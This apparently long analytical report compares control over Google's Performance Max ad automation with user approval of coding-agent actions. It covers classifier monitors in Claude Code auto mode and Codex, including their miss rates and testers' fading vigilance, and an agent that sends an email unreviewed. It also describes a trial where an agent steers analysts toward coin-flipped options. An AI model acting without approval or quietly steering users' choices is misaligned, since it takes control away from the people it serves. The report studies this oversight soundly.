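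Google had earlier tested a slider that let advertisers tell Performance Max which channels mattered more to them. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* reproduces the warning beside it, which said that the software already optimises total conversions (sales or other desired actions) and that moving the slider would "directly impact your performance". That is true, but an advertiser may know that customers who come through YouTube come back more often or return fewer goods. If the software lacks this information, moving the slider could improve the results the business cares about while reducing the conversions Google counts.

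Brand exclusions, which keep Performance Max from advertising on searches for particular brand names, can also matter a great deal, though they look like a minor setting. Suppose a campaign costs $1,000 and Google reports 50 sales, or $20 per sale. Twenty of the buyers had searched for the shop by name, and 18 of them would have bought without seeing an ad. The campaign therefore added only 32 sales, at $31.25 each. Excluding the shop's name would make the reported results worse, but could free money to find new customers.

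Advertisers can't rely on their keyword campaigns to prevent this overlap. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* says an exact match keyword in a search campaign normally takes priority, but Performance Max may still advertise on the brand name if, for example, the search campaign has a limited budget. *Google's Performance Max may stop serving brand searches* (Rijo, November 2026) reported that Google might leave such searches to dedicated search campaigns, with no setting for advertisers and no announced date. Many advertisers might welcome this change, but Google would be making the decision for them.

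### How strong the demand is

More than one million advertisers used Performance Max by April 2025, according to Akabas. Many must have joined before they could set negative keywords for each campaign, so the lack of control did not keep them away. But the figure doesn't include how much they spent or what else they used, and Google had moved users of the two older products to Performance Max. It shows that many advertisers will accept automation with little control, but not that they prefer it.

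Advertisers do not pay Google a separate fee for these controls, so the controls have no market price. But advertisers spend time maintaining them and can lose sales by choosing badly. Akabas says that more than 90 improvements to the software in 2024 raised conversions and their value by more than 10%. If the software keeps improving at a similar rate, a poorly chosen exclusion will cost advertisers more each year. The 10% figure comes from the seller, though, and conversions can include sales that would have happened without the ads.

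A better test would randomly divide an advertiser's customers between two campaigns, one with caps or exclusions and one without, then compare total sales and profit. Marvin says that advertisers can test the new channel controls with Google's own experiment tools. In August 2026, Ervin (2026) announced in *Make AI Max work for your business* that advertisers could also use those tools to test AI Max, a set of automated features for search campaigns, with their brand and location controls left on. Such a test measures what the automation adds for a business that has already decided to keep its controls, but not what the controls themselves cost or earn.

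Meta, which sells ads on Facebook and Instagram, has also moved towards automation. It introduced its Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, less than a year after Performance Max opened to everyone. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to automate advertising fully by the end of 2026, so that a business could supply a product image and a budget and let AI create the ad and choose its audience. These plans suggest that Meta expected to gain more by offering advertisers less work and better results than by trying to win over Google's unhappy customers with more manual control.

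### What the antitrust case found about keyword matching

The US government's search case against Google provides rare evidence of what happens when a dominant seller removes a control. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, mainly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), his decision on remedies, reviews his earlier findings about advertisers.

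Before 2014, advertisers on Google could limit an ad to searches that matched their keyword exactly or with minor grammatical variations. Google then stopped letting them opt out of broader matching. It still offers a setting called "exact match", but the setting no longer guarantees one. Broader matching brought more advertisers into each auction, which raised prices.

In a simplified ad auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid. Two shops have chosen the keyword "waterproof hiking boots" and bid $2.00 and $1.20, so the first shop wins and pays $1.20. A third shop chose only "hiking shoes" and bid $1.70. If Google matches that keyword to the same search, the first shop still wins but pays $1.70, which is 50 cents more for the same click. The third shop also has less control over which auctions it enters.

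Mehta also found that in 2020 Google had cut back its reports on which searches triggered ads, citing privacy, and that it had raised prices in steps small enough to look like ordinary fluctuations. He wrote that the change to the reports revealed "a monopolist unconcerned about product changes that have decreased advertisers' autonomy". Advertisers had divided their spending between search engines largely in line with each engine's market share. Most of the people they wanted to reach searched on Google, so advertisers who disliked a change there could do little about it.

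The government asked the court to restore true exact matching, and in September 2025 Mehta refused. He accepted that the remedy fitted the harm he had found, but because more than a decade had passed since Google removed the option, he wanted evidence that advertisers still needed it. The government called no advertiser to testify that they did. Its marketing expert, Kinshuk Jerath, testified that exact matching "still has a role to play", while a Google vice president said that automated bidding had largely removed the need for it.

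Google's argument has some merit. If the software correctly estimates that a poorly matched search has a 0.5% chance of producing a sale, it will bid 15 cents and probably lose the auction, so the match does little harm. Jerath answered that keywords determine which searches an ad may compete for, while automated bidding only sets the bid. An advertiser may also want to avoid a search that the software wrongly rates as promising. Google's decision to allow 10,000 negative keywords in each Performance Max campaign suggests that advertisers still value choosing their searches, even with automated bidding.

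Antitrust law may do little for customers who simply want more control. Mehta agreed that more detailed reports would help advertisers, but declined to order them because he saw no convincing evidence that they would increase competition. He did require Google to disclose important changes to its search ad auctions, which helps advertisers respond to those changes but doesn't let them opt out.

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the monopoly finding reversed, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The enforcers want to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Both sides asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

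### Customer pressure and market power

Google may have restored controls because advertisers demanded them. Advertisers complained for years, and Google repeatedly credited their feedback when it changed the product. Some of the changes also went against Google's apparent interest in steering as much spending as possible through Performance Max.

A more sceptical reading is that a dominant seller supplies only as much control as it needs to keep customers from leaving. This could explain why advertisers waited three years for negative keywords, and why most of the restored controls affect only minor parts of the automated decision. People in experiments accepted an algorithm when they could adjust it very slightly, so Google may not need to offer much more.

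The October 2026 controls fit both readings. Advertisers can limit spending on partner sites and Display, where Google shares the revenue with other companies, but they cannot divide a Performance Max budget among Google's own services. Google may therefore have given advertisers control where it had the least to lose. But advertisers may also have complained most about partner sites, in which case Google was responding to the strongest demand.

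A third possible motive is that Google had good reason to look responsive to advertisers after Mehta's 2024 ruling. It announced campaign-level negative keywords a few weeks later. Work on the feature had probably begun before the ruling, so the timing doesn't prove that the ruling influenced Google, but it makes the feature weaker evidence that customers' preferences alone can get a dominant company to change its product.

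Market power probably explains the delay better than it explains the automation. Mehta's findings concern text ads in search, while Performance Max also covers YouTube and Display, where advertisers have more alternatives. Meta competes for much of the same money and has also been removing manual choices. More competition might therefore give advertisers clearer reports and firmer spending caps without bringing back manual campaigns, because most businesses advertise to get sales and will give up a good deal of control if a rival's software finds them more customers.

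As with the car-parts merchants, the controls most likely to last are those that let advertisers give the software information it cannot get on its own, such as that a shop will run out of boots on Friday. Google has much less reason to let an advertiser move money from YouTube to Search on a hunch, unless that advertiser can credibly threaten to spend the money elsewhere.

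## Coding agents: how users treat the right to approve each action

Unlike an ad auction, which ends too quickly for an advertiser to approve every bid, a coding agent works slowly enough for its user to approve every action. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code required this approval unless users changed the settings.

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out programming tasks. If asked to speed up a shop's checkout page, for example, the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands to test the result and continues until the page is faster. An approval prompt pauses the agent before an action, such as deleting a folder, shows the user the action and lets them allow or refuse it. Claude Code's original default required approval for every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Users can override the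 agent at each prompt, so their answers show how people use control when they have a great deal of it.

### What people say they want from agents

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. For nine tasks, each from a different area of life such as travel, health or personal finance, participants said how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. They chose the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. On a five-point scale, they trusted a team of a human and an AI (3.43) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and both more than an AI alone (3.02).

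People who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. One wanted it to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. But people explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable answers, while in 48.0% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The question did not mention oversight, so demand for it is probably higher than 8.8%. In two thirds of the answers, people asked the AI to help or work alongside them, and many of them may have assumed they would have the final say.

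The survey also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $5 a month, and people who wanted more automation were more likely to say they would pay something. The survey didn't ask what people would pay for the right to approve the AI's actions.

A smaller study suggests that how much people want the right to approve an agent's actions depends on the task. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students give five tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send emails. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor, but between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and identifying which file to submit for a graded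 assignment.

In a study by Pochampally and colleagues, OpenClaw sent an email for each student without showing it to them first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task. One of them had told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have paused. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for a user's objection to an agent acting without permission, even when it has done the work well. But the email task also received the lowest rating for success (3.70, against at least 4.30 for the other tasks), so some of the regret may have been about the email's content.

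The researchers think people want to approve actions that cannot be undone and that others will see. Submitting the wrong assignment would have been more serious than sending a clumsy email, but the agent only named the file, and the student could check it before submitting. The tasks differed in too many ways for the study to prove which feature mattered. Each student also sent only one email, and someone who has to approve 50 actions in an afternoon may feel differently about being asked.

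### From manual approval to an automated check

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people used Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The 2018 forecasting experiments gave some reason to expect this pattern, since people who had been able to adjust a model were later more likely to use it unadjusted.

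Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

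Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't mean that experienced users intervened more overall. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while someone who has turned prompts off has to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

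The comparison by experience also mixes changes in people's habits with differences between people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted fewer prompts from the start, and people who disliked giving up control may have left.

In March, Anthropic offered an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews potentially risky actions in the user's place. The classifier allows actions that seem safe and within what the user asked for, and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The classifier should stop the agent from deleting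 branches on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of files and commands, and needs permission to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides on those requests. The paper illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

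According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex has the same limits under either system, and only the reviewer changes. In June, *The End of Code Review?* (2026), a guide for Codex users, still listed the human as the default reviewer. Anthropic went further and changed the default.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Claude Code offers auto mode as an option, first on the Team plan |
| April | Codex offers Auto-review as an option |
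| 10 July | Auto mode becomes generally available in Claude Code |
| 14 August | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | Anthropic starts to make it the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
| By 23 November | Auto mode is the default on every Claude Code plan |

In August, Anthropic kept auto mode optional for enterprise customers and for companies that use Claude through cloud providers, so that administrators could review the change. It planned to make auto mode their default within about a month. Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for recent versions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, also reported in November that the new default covered every plan.

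Administrators can still set a different default for their whole organisation or turn auto mode off, so an employer's preference can replace the programmers' own. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

### The figures behind the new default

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that people had stopped using approval prompts to review anything. Users approved 97% of the prompts, but that alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. It is more telling that many users chose to give up control they had by default. In 25% of interactive sessions, prompts were switched off from the start, and 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (text instructions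 that control a computer).

Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which a research company recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The published counts can be used to calculate how often the testers and auto mode agreed.

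| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. They also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

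By this measure, the prompts gave the testers only nominal control. They saw a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous, whereas the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could not recognise the worst forecasts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, because they were working in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Someone whose company database is at risk might read each prompt more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The fall in refusals over a session probably transfers best to real users, who also face long runs of harmless prompts.

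Evidence from real use points the same way but has its own problems. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and an AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. These percentages don't show how common such harm was across all sessions, because the systems may have flagged one mode more often than the other. For example, if they had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the flagged cases of serious harm would have made up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Users had also chosen their mode, perhaps based on how risky the work was.

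The automated check also makes mistakes. The developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

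Convenience probably mattered to users at least as much as safety. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also says that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Early adopters may already have been more productive or had work that was easier to automate, so auto mode itself may have added much less than 25%. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value.

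Nearly all these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product and has an interest in agents that people can leave running for hours. But OpenAI describes the same behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside the company had allowed every command that starts with "python", which can run almost anything. They also say frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions. Both companies concluded that constant approval requests were driving people to remove the safeguards altogether.

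Until 7 August, auto mode cost users slightly more because Anthropic charged for the text its classifier processed when checking each action. People who switched from manual approval were therefore paying a little to give up control, the reverse of a control premium. Others had previously run the agent with no checks, and they were paying the same small charge for extra safety.

### Approving steps and approving plans

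The same users who approved 97% of prompts rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes what to do before it edits anything, so approving a plan is a form of process control.

Judging a plan takes different knowledge from judging its steps. Suppose the agent proposes to speed up the shop's checkout page by removing a slow check on customers' addresses. A user who sees only the separate steps will approve edits to two files and then a test, since none of them looks dangerous, but a user who sees the plan can object at once that many customers mistype their addresses, which makes this a broken-leg case. A sensible plan can also include a command that would delete the wrong folder. Catching that takes technical knowledge and constant attention, which a classifier can supply more easily than a person.

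The gap between 39% and 3% exaggerates how much more people use their control over plans, because the percentages are per decision. In a session with one plan and 50 prompts, these rates would average 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 rejected commands. People who use plan mode have already shown that they want a say. Rejecting a plan may also mean no more than asking for a small revision, though a person who rejects two plans in five is clearly reading them.

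Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a broader study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, found a similar division of labour. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Manual approval was the default throughout, so many users were approving steps that the agent had chosen.

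People who knew more about the task left more steps to the agent between messages, even though they were best able to judge each one. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts may have left more to the agent because they could say more precisely what they wanted.

Deciding what to do does not guarantee effective control either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to study data and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the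 agent had no influence.

The agent's influence extended to the final recommendations. Knowing only which options the agent favoured, the researchers could predict 82% of them, compared with 61% if they always guessed the more common recommendation. Yet more than half the analysts felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

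Herdağdelen and colleagues cannot say how many analysts were persuaded and how many just went along. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and people might resist more on a project of their own. But the result matters for everyday use because when Claude Code stopped by itself in the February study, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. If the agent also argues for one approach, users may still make the choice but mostly pick that one.

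### Whether the demand for control has moved

Some users who stopped approving each step still control certain kinds of action. Vorwerck interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses it for all his coding but reviews each comment the agent writes on colleagues' code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a software company, said that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," and he checks every action by hand when the agent works on live systems.

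These exceptions closely match what the students wanted when OpenClaw emailed a professor. Anthropic chose the customers and published their stories to promote auto mode, so the stories are poor evidence of how common such habits are. But Anthropic had little reason to invent examples of people switching automation off.

Users can also keep control by setting rules in advance. An organisation can list actions that auto mode must never approve, and a user can require a prompt for a particular tool in any mode. These rules resemble an advertiser's negative keywords and spare people from deciding each time. Claude Code also returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

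Final review is another way to keep control without interrupting the work. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. He had outcome control, since he could accept, change or discard them. Until someone puts it into use, code is easier to take back than a sent email. However, 25% more pull requests means 25% more to review, and a tired reviewer could approve finished changes as automatically as the testers approved commands. None of the figures from Anthropic or OpenAI measure how carefully people review the finished work.

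The evidence that people don't value step-by-step approval is stronger than the evidence that their demand for control has moved elsewhere. Anthropic published only one figure for rejected plans, with no earlier figure for comparison, so users may have cared about plans just as much when they were also approving every command. Some users are giving up plans too. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, says that he had abandoned plan mode by June and moved all his work to auto mode. People's stated preferences also remain more cautious than their behaviour, as in the negotiation experiment where more participants wanted an adviser than a delegate.

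The new default will make later usage figures harder to interpret. Before August, people had to change a setting to avoid the prompts, so the 25% of sessions that started without them reflected a deliberate choice by someone. People now have to change a setting to get the prompts back, and, as Vonk notes, the new default also applies to everyone who never thought about the question. A high share of sessions in auto mode will therefore be weak evidence of what users want. The share of people who return to manual approval, and the work they do it for, would be much better evidence. The rate at which users reject plans would also be useful evidence. If it falls as agents get better at guessing what people want, companies will have the same argument for automating plan approval that they had for automating command approval.
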